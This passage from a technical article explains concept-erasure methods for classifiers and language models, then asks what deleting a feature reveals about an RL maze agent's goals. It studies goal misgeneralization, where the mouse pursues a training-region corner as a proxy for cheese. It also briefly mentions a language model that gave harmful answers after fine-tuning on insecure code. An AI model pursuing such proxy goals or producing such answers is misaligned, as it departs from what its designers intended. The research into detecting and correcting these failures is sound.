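2. Project out the directions that correlate with the concept.
3. Undo the whitening.

In symbols, the edited activations are

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}} W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[x]),$$

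where $W$ does the whitening, $W^{+}$ undoes it, $\Sigma_{XZ}$ holds the covariances between the activations and the concept, and $P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}}$ is the projection onto the whitened directions that carry the concept. For a yes-or-no concept such as grass, there is at most one such direction. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that erasing a concept with a steering vector is a special case of LEACE, in which the activations already average zero and need no whitening.

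After the edit, no linear reader, meaning anything that works from a weighted sum of the activations, can predict the concept better than a constant guess. Belrose and colleagues prove that this is true if and only if the average activations are the same with and without the concept. Of all the linear edits that achieve this, LEACE changes the activations least, measured by average squared distance. The guarantee covers only the data used to fit the edit, so a probe may still do slightly better than chance on new photographs.

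LEACE's guarantee also doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers. If an activation is 0 for every photograph with sand and equally often +1 and −1 for photographs with grass, its average is zero for both backgrounds. LEACE would therefore leave it unchanged, yet squaring it reveals the background perfectly. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, found that both projection and LEACE can leave such nonlinear information in bird classifiers. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) offers a method that also targets nonlinear classifiers, and measures how much useful information is lost as the erasure proceeds. The linear guarantee is enough for an edit just before a linear output layer, but may not be for an edit in an early layer, because the layers that follow are nonlinear.

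### When the cue and the label go together

LEACE makes the background unpredictable, which is more than the repair of the cow classifier required. In the training photographs with a correlation of 0.9, the shape of the animal is itself a good guide to the background, and anyone who saw a cow and guessed "grass" would be right 95% of the time. To prevent this, LEACE has to alter the shape information. It turns $(c, s)$ into $(c - 0.9s,\ 0)$, with the following effect on the probability of "cow":

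| Photograph | Unedited | Background deleted | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Cow on sand | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Camel on sand | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Camel on grass | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.13 |

All four labels are correct after LEACE, but the classifier barely separates ordinary cows from ordinary camels, and a little noise would make it fail. Anyone who knows the animal can also still infer the background from the logit, which is 0.1 for cows on grass and 1.9 for cows on sand.

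*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a cue and a label are associated, hiding the cue from linear probes across the whole population either removes the activations' linear information about the label or leaves the cue readable among examples with the same label.

They tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays. The label was a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was a chest tube, which is a common treatment for a collapsed lung and a known shortcut for classifiers. About 88% of the X-rays with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one. After LEACE, an attacker could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. He and colleagues therefore modified LEACE to remove only the differences within each diagnosis. This restored most of the accuracy that a linear classifier had lost under LEACE, without making the tube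 much easier for an attacker to detect within a diagnosis. In the cow example, their version would leave $(c,\ 0.9c)$, giving every cow a logit of 2.8 and a probability of 0.94 whatever it stood on.

Erasing a spurious feature can do more harm than good when the feature is strongly associated with the class. In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) tested several erasure methods on Waterbirds, a set of pictures made by pasting birds onto photographs of land or water. In the training pictures, 95% of landbirds appear over land and 95% of waterbirds over water, while the test pictures split each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds. Pont and Garth took features from a frozen image network, erased the background information from them, and trained a new linear output layer on the edited features. They then measured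 worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background the classifier handles worst.

Without any erasure, worst-group accuracy was 56.5%. Iterative nullspace projection lowered it to 27.9% and LEACE to 13.7%. Erasing the background probably also removed most of the information about the bird. More than three-quarters of the training pictures showed landbirds, so an output layer with little information left would tend to predict "landbird" and misclassify the waterbirds. When Pont and Garth first trained a small network to transform the features so that the bird and the background overlapped less, worst-group accuracy with LEACE was 74.5%.

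Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, instead propose an erasure that keeps the covariance between the activations and the label. It also scored 13.7% on Waterbirds. In the cow example, it would keep the same quantity as LEACE, $c - 0.9s$, but enlarge it, so a newly trained output layer could do no better than with LEACE.

### What a repair depends on

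Deleting the background worked in the first cow example because the network also represented shape, its output layer already used shape correctly, and the background could not affect the output in any other way. Each of these conditions can fail in a real network.

If the network had never learned to represent shape, its logit might be just $2s$. Deleting $s$ would then give every photograph a logit of 0 and a probability of 0.5. The classifier would no longer be misled by the beach, but it wouldn't recognise a cow anywhere. This could happen if every cow in the training photographs stands on grass.

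The network may also represent the cue and something useful in the same place. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) trained small networks to compress colours into four or five numbers and then reconstruct the colours. They trained the networks to represent red with the first number, then deleted that number by zeroing its weights. In one network this ruined cyan as badly as red, because the network used that number for both. In another, extra training had kept the network from using that number for other colours, and only red was lost. Classifiers have a similar problem when a cue is hard to separate from the object. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) compares training methods meant to discourage shortcuts and finds that they work best when the shortcut can be isolated from the foreground.

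One way to separate features after training is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, in the hope that each will represent one concept. In their 2024 work on sparse feature circuits, Marks and colleagues traced which of these sparse features influenced a classifier's answers, and a person then chose the irrelevant ones to delete. But deleting sparse features does not always remove a concept more precisely than deleting the model's own activations. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, deleted concepts such as parts of speech and news topics from two language models and measured how much more the deletion hurt the chosen concept than the others. Sparse features did better than the models' own activations in 38 of 40 comparisons when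 the researchers weakened each activation according to how typical it was of the concept, but in only 19 of 40 when they set the activations to zero. None of these concepts was a spurious cue, so the results show how precisely a concept can be deleted, not whether deleting a spurious cue repairs a classifier.

A network can also represent the intended feature without using it. If shape is present in the activations but has a weight of zero in the output layer, deleting the background still gives a probability of 0.5. The outputs are the same as those of a network that never learned shape, but this network is much easier to fix, because only the output layer needs retraining. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, report that ordinary training on Waterbirds gave a worst-group accuracy of 75.8%. Retraining just the output layer on balanced pictures raised it to 89.8% without deleting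 anything, so the network evidently already contained much of the information about the birds.

However, retraining on unbalanced data can undo much of a repair. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, which a classifier used to predict each person's profession. The classifier's accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between how often it correctly recognised women and men in the same profession shrank from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the output layer to the edited representations, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap rose to 0.158. A theorem by He and colleagues suggests this was possible because gender and profession are associated, so the edited representations could still differ between women and men in the same profession.

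A network can represent a concept without relying on it. *ICON decomposition* (2026) argues that a probe's success in reading a concept from a layer is not a good measure of whether the network relies on that concept. Deleting concepts gives more direct evidence. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest sets of concepts that would preserve a classifier's answer when they erased all the others on their list. "Harbour" alone was enough for some pictures of ships, as was "forest" for some pictures of deer.

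### A second route to the output

Deleting one copy of a cue does not help much if the network has another. Suppose the cow classifier's logit is $c + 0.5s_1 + 1.5s_2$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ both equal the background. This classifier behaves exactly like the original. If we delete $s_1$, the cow on the beach gets a logit of −0.5, or a 0.38 probability of "cow", so the classifier still answers "camel".

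Wang and Lu found that a network copies a spurious cue to other locations as it processes an image. They gave a classifier two versions of each picture, one with the cue and one without. One layer at a time, they replaced the activations at the cue's location in the first version with those from the second. In the early layers, this changed the output about as much as removing the cue from the picture. From roughly 60% of the way through the network, it usually had little effect, because the cue's influence had already spread to other locations.

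A repair based on this finding leaves the classifier unchanged. For each picture, one small network chooses a layer where the cue has not yet spread too far, and another fills in the activations that layer would have had without the cue. Worst-group accuracy rose from 75.8% to 93.8% on Waterbirds and from 47.7% to 77.3% on UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object are misleading. Using the single best layer for every picture gave 91.4% and 73.9%. The method needs someone to mark where the cue is in each picture, including the test pictures, so it would not find a shortcut that nobody suspected.

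Another approach is to delete the cue at every layer. Belrose and colleagues call this concept scrubbing. They fit LEACE to the first layer, edit its activations, and pass the edited activations on before repeating the process at the next layer, because each edit changes what later layers receive. When they scrubbed part-of-speech information from the language model LLaMA 7B, its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Deleting the same number of random directions left the error at 0.69, so the damage came from what they removed and not just from the size of the edit.

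### Removal during fine-tuning

Researchers can also delete the cue while the classifier is still learning, instead of editing the finished classifier. Casademunt and colleagues introduced one such method, concept ablation fine-tuning, in 2025. During fine-tuning, in which an existing model is trained further on a new task, the method projects out an unwanted direction in every forward pass. The finished model then runs without the projection.

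The cow example shows why this can work. Suppose a network already represents both $c$ and $s$, its new output layer starts with weights of zero, and every training cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. In ordinary training, $c$ and $s$ are equal in every photograph, so their weights receive identical updates and stay equal. The resulting classifier is undecided about a cow on a beach. If a projection sets $s$ to zero throughout training, the weight on $s$ receives no updates and stays at zero. The classifier has to learn from shape, and it still ignores the background after the projection is switched off. But if the weight on $s$ had been 2 before fine-tuning, it would still be 2 afterwards, so the method is better at preventing new reliance on the cue than at removing existing reliance.

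Casademunt and colleagues tested the method on a language model that began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on insecure code. The projection reduced such answers about tenfold without changing the training data.

Fel and colleagues leave the cue in the activations and penalise the model for using it. They measure how much the output changes when the activations vary along the cue's direction, square the result, and add it to the training loss, multiplied by a chosen constant $\lambda$. If the measure is the change in the logit when $s$ is deleted, the penalty in the cow example is $\lambda w_s^2$, where $w_s$ is the output layer's weight on the background. Because the researchers chose to penalise the background and not shape, training favours shape even when the two cues fit the data equally well. On a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird matched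 its background, the penalty raised worst-group accuracy to its ceiling.

Training against a direction can also lead the network to represent the cue in a different way, which it may then use instead. Fel and colleagues observed some cues moving to new directions and others becoming nonlinearly encoded, though a newly fitted linear probe could still find the cue in most of their experiments.

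## What removing a feature could do to an agent

Deleting the grass feature from the cow classifier could change only the label it gives an image. In the maze network, deleting a "corner" feature could send the mouse to the cheese, send it to the corner by a longer path, or leave it bumping into walls, depending on the feature's role in the network.

A feature in an agent might encode where something is, such as the square that holds the cheese. It might encode which steps lead to that thing, or how much it is worth to the agent, meaning how strongly the agent prefers it. If the agent has more than one target, the feature might also encode which one is currently active. What an outcome is worth to the agent can differ from the reward the game gives. The corner of the maze gives no reward, but a mouse that passes up cheese to get there behaves as if the corner were valuable.

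### A fork in the maze

Suppose that a mouse stands at a fork. Cheese worth 5 lies 3 steps to the left, and a corner worth 10 lies 8 steps to the right. The episode ends at whichever the mouse reaches first, so it can't have both. It heads for the target with the higher value of

$$m\,w\,\gamma^{d},$$

where $w$ is the target's worth, $d$ is the number of steps the mouse expects to need, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, here 0.9. The switch $m$ is 1 if the target is active and 0 if it is not. The cheese comes to $5 \times 0.9^3 = 3.65$ and the corner to $10 \times 0.9^8 = 4.30$, so the mouse goes to the corner.

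| What the edit removes | Value of cheese | Value of corner | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.65 | 4.30 | Corner |
| The corner's worth | 3.65 | 0 | Cheese |
| The corner's position | 3.65 | 4.30 | Corner |
| One step of the route to the corner | 3.65 | 3.87 | Corner |
| The cheese's position | None | 4.30 | Corner |

An edit that devalues the corner removes the mouse's reason to go there, though the mouse still registers where the corner is. Because the cheese keeps its value, the edit also retargets the mouse, which now goes competently to the cheese. In a maze without cheese, the same edit would leave the mouse with nothing to head for.

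Removing information about a target can make an agent more likely to pursue it. Without the corner's position, the mouse still prefers the corner but has to estimate how far away it is. In the table, this estimate is assumed to be the training average of 8 steps, which happens to be correct at this fork. If the corner were really 12 steps away, an unedited mouse would value it at 2.82 and take the cheese, while the edited mouse would still assume 8 steps and head for the corner.

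For the cheese, the table instead assumes that the later layers treat a missing signal as missing cheese. With nothing drawing it toward the cheese, the mouse goes to the corner. It already went to the corner before the feature was removed, so an experimenter who watched only this fork would see no effect.

An edit to the route might delete the information that a passage is open. If the way round takes 9 steps, the corner's value is still higher than the cheese's, and the mouse takes a new route to the same target. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, produced this kind of detour in a puzzle-solving agent, though by adding vectors rather than removing a feature. If the way round took 10 steps, the extra distance would lower the corner's value to 3.49 and the mouse would take the cheese, even though the corner would be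 worth as much as before on reaching it. An edit that damaged the representation of all walls would cause a loss of skill, because the mouse needs that representation to reach anything.

At this fork, turning off the corner's switch has the same effect as removing the corner's worth. The two edits would have different effects in an agent that uses a signal to choose its target, such as one that goes to the corner under a red light and the cheese under a green one. Without the corner's worth, the agent would still go to the cheese under the green light but would have nothing to pursue under the red one. Without the signal, it would behave the same way under both lights.

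The size of an edit also matters. Removing 15% of the corner's value would lower it to 3.66 and the mouse would still go there, but removing 16% would send the mouse to the cheese. Most agents with an actor choose by probability rather than always taking the best option, so an experimenter can detect smaller effects by recording the probability of each move at the fork instead of only the final destination.

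The formula describes preferences, so this account doesn't require a real network to multiply worths by discounts. A trained policy may make roughly the same choices with a different calculation.

### Telling blinding from devaluing

Moving the cheese to 1 step from the fork raises its value to 4.50, so the unedited mouse takes it. Removing either the cheese's position or its worth sends the mouse to the corner, so the mouse's behavior at this fork can't show which edit it received.

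To test whether the edit only blinds the mouse to the cheese, we can compare the edited network's moves with those of the unedited network on a picture of the same maze with the cheese removed. Mini and colleagues made this comparison for the maze network. If the moves differ, the edit did more or less than blind the mouse. If they match, the edit may have either blinded the mouse to the cheese or made it stop valuing the cheese, since both usually lead to the same moves.

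A better test would put the cheese where it affects the best route even for a mouse that gives it no value. Suppose the cheese lies 3 steps along the 8-step corridor to the corner, and a 10-step path reaches the corner without touching the cheese. The unedited mouse takes the cheese, because it gets 3.65 from the cheese and would get only 3.49 from the corner by the longer path. A blinded mouse heads down the corridor for the corner and runs into the cheese by accident. A mouse that registers the cheese but gives it no value has a reason to take the longer path, because the cheese would end the episode before it reached the corner.

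Procgen's mazes have no loops, so someone would have to build a maze with one for this test. In training, the mouse never gained anything by avoiding cheese, so it may never have learned to go round it, even if it registers the cheese. Running into the cheese would therefore be only weak evidence of blinding, though going round it would be good evidence of devaluing.

An experimenter can also use a probe to check whether the layers after the edit still contain the cheese's position. If they do, the edit has not erased the position, but those layers may not use it.

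If an agent starts running into hazards such as saws after a feature is removed, it may have stopped detecting them, or it may still detect them but no longer avoid them. Observing the collisions isn't enough to determine which happened.

### Where an agent could keep its target

A model-based agent separates the roles most clearly, because its model predicts both where each action leads and how much reward follows. If someone lowered the predicted reward at the corner, the next search would find a route to the cheese with no loss of skill. Changing the prediction of where one passage leads would produce a detour. But real systems of this kind can store a target in more than one place. MuZero, which Bush and colleagues describe as a planner that searches with a learned model, also learns value estimates and a policy that guide its search, and either could keep steering the search toward the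 corner after someone edited the predicted reward.

A value-based agent combines worth, distance and route in a single number for each action. At the fork, $Q$ is 3.65 for going left and 4.30 for going right. Suppose the agent stores these numbers in a table and an experimenter lowers the 4.30 to zero. The mouse now goes left at the fork. But if it starts one step down the right-hand path, going on to the corner is worth 4.78 and going back for the cheese is worth 3.28, so it still goes to the corner. The edit changed the decision at the fork but not the agent's target elsewhere. If a network computes all its $Q$ values from shared features, editing one feature might remove the corner's worth throughout the maze, but the network isn't guaranteed to have such a feature.

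An actor has even less need for a separate record of worth, because training adjusts only the probabilities of its actions. In an extreme case described by Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, an agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The most compressed representation that lets the actor choose perfectly has two states, "accept" and "reject". It contains neither the part's shape nor the reward for a correct decision, so it has no target to delete. The example shows that an actor could behave as if it had a target without storing anything an experimenter could label "worth", although trained networks are not compressed this far and the maze network does track the cheese.

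No experiments seem to have tested these predictions on Q-learning agents, the most common value-based kind. *How Do You Act?* (2020) comes fairly close in method. It sets between 5% and 90% of the units in one layer of an actor to zero and records the agent's actions and total reward. But the agent was not a Q-learner, and reward alone can't show whether the removal damaged a skill or changed the agent's target. The predictions about model-based agents also rest on how those agents work, not on removal experiments.

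### Why an edit to the critic may change nothing

In the trained maze and CoinRun agents, the actor alone chooses the moves, but the actor and critic take their input from the same layers. Suppose those layers end in just two activations, $h_1$ and $h_2$. The actor's preference for right over left is $h_1$, and the critic's estimate of future reward is $h_1 + 3h_2$. Setting $h_2$ to zero can change the critic's estimate a great deal, but the actor's preference stays at $h_1$, so the agent makes the same moves. Setting $h_1$ to zero would affect both outputs.

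If training resumed, editing the critic so that it no longer assigned a high value to the corner could gradually change the actor, because the critic would score the actor's moves differently.

When an agent's actor and critic share layers, a feature in those layers may be there mainly for the critic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that the two can compete over shared layers because the actor needs features for choosing actions and the critic needs features for predicting returns. Garcin and colleagues trained PPO agents on Procgen games with separate networks for the actor and critic. Compared with a shared network, the critic's layers carried 35% more information about which training level the agent was in, and the actor's carried 20% less.

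When the actor and critic were separate networks, both carried more information about future reward than a shared network did, by 41% for the critic and 37% for the actor. So a probe can find value information in an actor's layers even when the actor does not have to predict value. To learn whether the actor uses that information, an experimenter has to check whether removing it changes the action probabilities.

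### From "it changed the behaviour" to "it was the goal"

Someone who deletes a feature $F$ and sees the agent go elsewhere may conclude that $F$ was its goal. Written out, the argument needs several steps:

1. The edit removed $F$ from the activations.
2. It left everything else that matters roughly as it was.
3. The later layers processed the edited activations in their normal way.
4. The agent then went to a different place.
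5. So the agent's choice of destination depended on $F$.
6. If the choice of destination depends on a feature, that feature is the agent's goal.
7. So $F$ was the agent's goal.

The sixth step is false. At the fork, removing a passage so that the route to the corner is 2 steps longer sends the mouse to the cheese, but the passage was not the mouse's goal. Removing the position of a nearby piece of cheese, or a signal that selects the target, can also change the destination. To conclude that $F$ encoded the corner's worth, an experimenter needs to show that the mouse still registers the corner, can still get there, and now reaches some other target competently.

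We also can't conclude that $F$ was not the goal just because removing it changed nothing. The network might hold a second copy of $F$, the edit might have been too small to change the agent's choice, or a default might have replaced what the edit removed.

The first three steps of the argument are claims about the edit itself, and each needs its own control.

### Incomplete removal

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, tested how thoroughly several methods remove a feature. They gave the language model BERT sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door", where the verb must agree with "boy", not "keys". They edited the information about whether the subject was singular or plural, then examined the result with a new probe trained on different sentences from those used to design the edit.

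A perfect removal should leave the probe undecided between singular and plural. For a feature with two possible values, their completeness score is

$$c = 1 - 2\,|p - 0.5|,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the probe gives to "singular". If the probe is still 90% sure, the score is 0.2. In BERT's final layer, iterative nullspace projection, the repeated projection that researchers have also used on classifiers, scored only 0.33. A related method scored 0.30.

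A third method, AlterRep, uses the same classifiers as iterative nullspace projection but pushes the activations towards the opposite value instead of deleting the information. Its completeness was 1.00, and it reduced BERT's accuracy on the task from almost 99% to nearly zero, as one would expect if BERT relied on the feature and AlterRep had reversed it. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since reported perfect completeness for a newer method in tests of grammatical agreement on two other language models.

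Canby and colleagues suggest that the deletion methods scored poorly because they create a case that neither the model nor the probe was trained on. A sentence can have "boys" in place of "boy", but no English sentence has a subject without number. Similarly, an experimenter can draw a maze without cheese and compare its activations with the edited ones, but can't draw a maze without a top-right corner to make the same comparison.

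For an agent, the equivalent of AlterRep is to replace the target's position encoded in the activations instead of deleting it. If the edited activations place the cheese in the lower right and the mouse goes there, the edit has evidently changed something that guides the mouse. This is stronger evidence than if the mouse only stopped going to the cheese, since many kinds of damage could cause that.

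### Side effects

An edit can also remove too much. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, imagines editing a language model's activations for "The man with the children [blank] at us" to delete the information about whether each noun is singular or plural. The model then stops preferring "waves" to "wave", which seems to show that it had been using that information. But the edit might also have damaged the model's information about which noun is the verb's subject, which could explain the result equally well.

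Harding's remedy is to train probes for other properties and require their predictions to stay about the same after the edit. In a maze, the natural properties to check are the walls and the mouse's position. Canby and colleagues turned this requirement into a selectivity score, which compares a probe's predictions about an untargeted feature before and after the edit. Iterative nullspace projection scored 0.78 and AlterRep 0.72, so even the edit that completely changed its target somewhat disturbed the other noun's grammatical number.

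Probes can check only the properties someone thought to list. A second control is to make random edits of the same size and measure how much they change the agent's behavior. If deleting 11 random channels alters the mouse's route as often as deleting the 11 that track the cheese, the loss of information about the cheese probably explains little of the change.

Harding also requires the output to get worse in an expected way. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. After the edit, a split of 50% each would suggest that the model had lost the information about whether the subject is singular or plural. A switch to 99% "was" and 1% "were" would not, even if it made the answer wrong, because "was" is still singular. Similarly, a mouse that no longer values the corner should go to the cheese by a sensible route. Wandering would suggest that the edit had caused other damage.

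General damage can be subtle. According to Millière and Buckner's *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (2024), neural networks often spread a concept across many units, each of which also helps to encode other concepts. Disabling some units therefore affects several functions at once, and performance tends to decline gradually. For example, in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024), a maze-solving agent reduced to only the strongest component of the filters for each channel still solved mazes, but took longer because it made some wrong moves.

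A few wrong moves at a fork could look like a change of target. Testing the edited agent in mazes with only one target would help distinguish the two. If the mouse can no longer reliably reach the cheese when the cheese is the only target, its failure to reach the cheese at a fork is weak evidence about its preferences.

### Activations that no image produces

An edit may remove the right feature and still produce activations that the later layers have never received. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with geometry. Suppose the natural activations of two units always lie within a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge. An experimenter who combines the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gets (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about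 1.41 from its centre.

When an experimenter resamples only some of the channels, the result may be a combination of activations that no image produces, even though each copied activation comes from a real image. Grant and colleagues compared natural and edited activations for three common editing methods, including one that shifts activations along an average difference. All three produced activations that diverged from the natural ones.

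An edit that produces unusual activations is sometimes harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activations $h$ by a matrix $W$, and the edit adds a vector $v$ for which $Wv = 0$, then $W(h+v) = Wh$ and the layer's output is unchanged. An edit that affects only the critic is harmless to the actor in this way. In other cases, the unusual activations may trigger a pathway that real images don't. The agent could then behave as the experimenter predicted, but through a different mechanism from its usual one. It could also behave normally in every test and then go wrong in an untested setting.

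An experimenter can measure how far the edited activations are from natural ones, and can vary the size of the edit to see whether the effect grows smoothly or appears only at extreme values. Grant and colleagues added a penalty for unnatural activations to the procedure that finds the edit. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this reduced the divergence without making the edits less accurate. If a real input without the feature exists, such as a maze without cheese, comparing with that is simpler.

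### What it takes to represent something

To call the deleted activations a representation of the cheese, or of its worth, is to claim more than that deleting them had an effect. Harding proposes three criteria, drawn from the philosophy of cognitive science:

- The activations carry information about the property.
- The system uses that information to perform its task.
- The activations could misrepresent the property.

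Information is too easy to find in a system to count as representation on its own. Millière and Buckner give the example of throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent it. Baker, Lange and colleagues add in *Use and usability* (2026) that information can be relevant to a system's goals but stored in a form that the rest of the system can't use. Removal experiments are valuable mainly because they test whether the system uses the information.

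Harding tests for misrepresentation by correcting the activations. If the mouse goes to an empty square because its activations represent the cheese as being there, changing them to represent the true position should send it to the cheese. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same idea to a network that nearly follows an algorithm for judging whether two inputs are the same. When the network treats two different inputs as the same and gives the wrong answer, it is natural to say that it has misrepresented them.

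*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that the third criterion, misrepresentation, is unnecessary, and that tying the criteria to a particular task makes claims about representation less general.

The disagreement has some bearing on proxy goals. A mouse that passes the cheese on its way to the corner need not be wrong about where the cheese is, but it is less clear whether the mouse misrepresents the corner's value. A critic that predicts a reward of 10 at an empty corner is wrong, but an actor that prefers the corner makes no prediction, so its preference is mistaken only by the standard of the task its designers intended.

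Even a feature that meets all three criteria may not have an obvious meaning. Baker and colleagues describe decades of research showing that a region of the frog's brain responds to small, dark, moving spots and controls how the frog catches prey. Researchers still disagree about exactly what the activity represents. Similarly, a feature that makes a mouse turn towards cheese might mean "cheese is here", "this square is worth reaching" or simply "turn left". Moving the cheese so that the route to it starts with a right turn would test whether the feature means "turn left".

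## The maze agent and the removal of the cheese and the corner

The maze mouse often has to choose between the cheese, which its designers wanted it to pursue, and the top-right corner, where it found cheese in training. Mini and colleagues tried to change that choice by editing the network's activations while it ran. One edit made the mouse largely ignore the cheese and head for the corner, but their attempt to weaken the corner's influence had almost no effect. A repair like the one for the cow classifier would have done the opposite, removing the corner's influence and keeping the cheese's.

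### Predicting where the mouse will go

The researchers first studied the mouse without editing anything. They ran the network in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 runs in which the mouse faced a real choice, meaning that the maze had a decision square and the cheese lay outside the 5 by 5 training region. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these runs, so anyone who always guessed "cheese" would be right that often.

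To do better, they used logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements of a maze and converts the total into a probability. Using three distances raised the accuracy to 82.4% on mazes kept aside for testing. The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese if the cheese was far from the top-right square in a straight line, or far from the decision square, measured either in steps or in a straight line.

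The distance between the cheese and the corner was the most informative of the three features. Without it, accuracy fell to 75.9%, while dropping either of the others left it just under 82%. In one maze, the mouse went four squares out of its way for cheese near the corner, but in another it would not go two squares for cheese further from the corner. So the mouse pursues both the cheese and the corner, and cheese attracts it more in places that resemble its training.

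The effect of straight-line distance from the decision square would be odd if it is real, because walls make that distance irrelevant to how soon the reward arrives. Mini and colleagues take it as a sign that seeing cheese close by activates the pursuit of cheese. But the evidence for the effect is shaky. Straight-line distance is highly correlated with the number of steps (0.89), and its effect changed sign in a regression that included three further distances. Across 13 networks with different training regions, more steps to the cheese made the mouse less likely to get it in all 13, but straight-line distance had the expected effect in only nine.

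"The corner" is a slightly imprecise name for the mouse's other target. In some mazes, the mouse goes to neither the cheese nor the corner and settles on the right-hand side, well below the corner. The researchers at first dismissed these cases as exceptions, but later concluded that the mouse's goals were more complicated than reaching the cheese and the corner.

### Widening the training region

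Langosco and colleagues tested how much the correlation between cheese and corner has to weaken before the mouse stops relying on location. A mouse trained with the cheese always in the corner square ignored cheese elsewhere and went to the corner. Enlarging the region where the cheese could appear during training made the mouse better at finding cheese placed anywhere in the maze. But the mouse kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This somewhat surprised the team, because by then location was a poor guide to the cheese even in training. One of the researchers who later studied these networks found a few episodes in which even the network trained on the 15 by 15 region missed the cheese.

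(There are other ways to weaken the correlation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilds this maze with the top-left corner as the usual place for the cheese. One of its methods for editing levels puts the cheese at a random position with a chosen probability and in the corner otherwise.)

In the online discussion of Mini and colleagues' results, the persistence of the proxy led to an argument about whether training favours whatever earns the most reward, with inductive bias only breaking ties. One participant argued that the 5 by 5 network contradicts this view, because it learned something like "go to the corner", which does not maximise the training reward. This participant's explanation was that the network learned several goals, which different situations activate. Another participant doubted that anyone holds the tie-breaking view, because it implies that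 training would usually produce a network that simply memorised its training data.

The behaviour is less of a problem for the tie-breaking view than it may seem, because a mouse that heads for the corner but turns to the cheese when near it would earn nearly the full reward in training. This mouse behaves roughly like that. The result does count against the idea that a network with a high training reward must have learned one simple goal. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023), a follow-up study of the same network, offers what its author calls a wild guess about how the behaviour arose. The mouse may have first learned to go to the corner, then learned to find the cheese until it succeeded almost every time, after which nothing in training would remove the older habit.

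### Eleven channels that track the cheese

Mini and colleagues looked for channels that followed the cheese among the 128 channels about halfway through the network. In channel 55, activations were around 0.6 at the cheese and around −0.2 elsewhere. When they moved the cheese to the left, the positive patch moved with it. They checked the other channels by eye and found eleven in all that followed the cheese.

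The simplest removal they tried was to set channel 55 to zero. Across dozens of mazes, this made the mouse slightly but reliably less drawn to the cheese and had no other visible effect. One would expect a small effect if ten other channels carry much the same information.

A channel that follows the cheese might also carry other information, so the researchers tested the eleven channels by replacing their activations with those from a different maze, the donor. If the channels matter only because they encode the cheese's position, a donor with its cheese in the same place should not change the mouse's behavior, and a donor with its cheese elsewhere should make the mouse act as if the cheese were where the donor has it.

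They tried this at the decision squares of 200 mazes. The mouse's most probable action changed in 40% of them when the donor's cheese was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. In their examples, the mouse went to the donor's cheese position if that was close to the training region. If the donor's cheese was in the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top-right corner. It often ignores real cheese in such places too.

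The 11% shows that the channels also carry something besides the cheese's position. This may be because each activation at this depth depends on a patch of the maze rather than a single square, so walls near the cheese could easily affect it.

A second version of the test gave weaker results. In 30 mazes, the researchers measured how much resampling changed the action probabilities on average over every open square. They compared the cheese-tracking channels with eleven others chosen at random:

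| Channels resampled | Donor with cheese in the same place | Donor with cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The 0.88% change is about 70% of the change that a random donor caused. It would be zero if the cheese-tracking channels encoded only the cheese's position. The control does support a weaker claim, since the cheese's position made a clear difference for these channels and no difference in the expected direction for the others.

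Mini and colleagues suggest that they may have picked channels with an unusually large influence on the mouse. Channel 55 alone gave 0.18% for the same position and 0.31% for a random one, while channel 52, a random choice for comparison, gave 0.06% for both. An average over all squares can also be small despite a large change at the few squares where the mouse must make a decision. The 40% and 11% figures are therefore more informative about where the mouse ends up, but they have no random-channel control.

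### Moving the mouse with one activation

The researchers could also write a false cheese position into the network by changing one activation out of 32,768. They picked a square in the maze and set the activation at the corresponding point on channel 55's grid to +5.5, about nine times the channel's usual peak. The mouse often went to that square and ignored the real cheese. Setting every other activation in channel 55 to −0.2, while keeping one large value at the chosen square, worked about as well. It also made the real cheese slightly less attractive, presumably because it erased the positive patch at the cheese's position.

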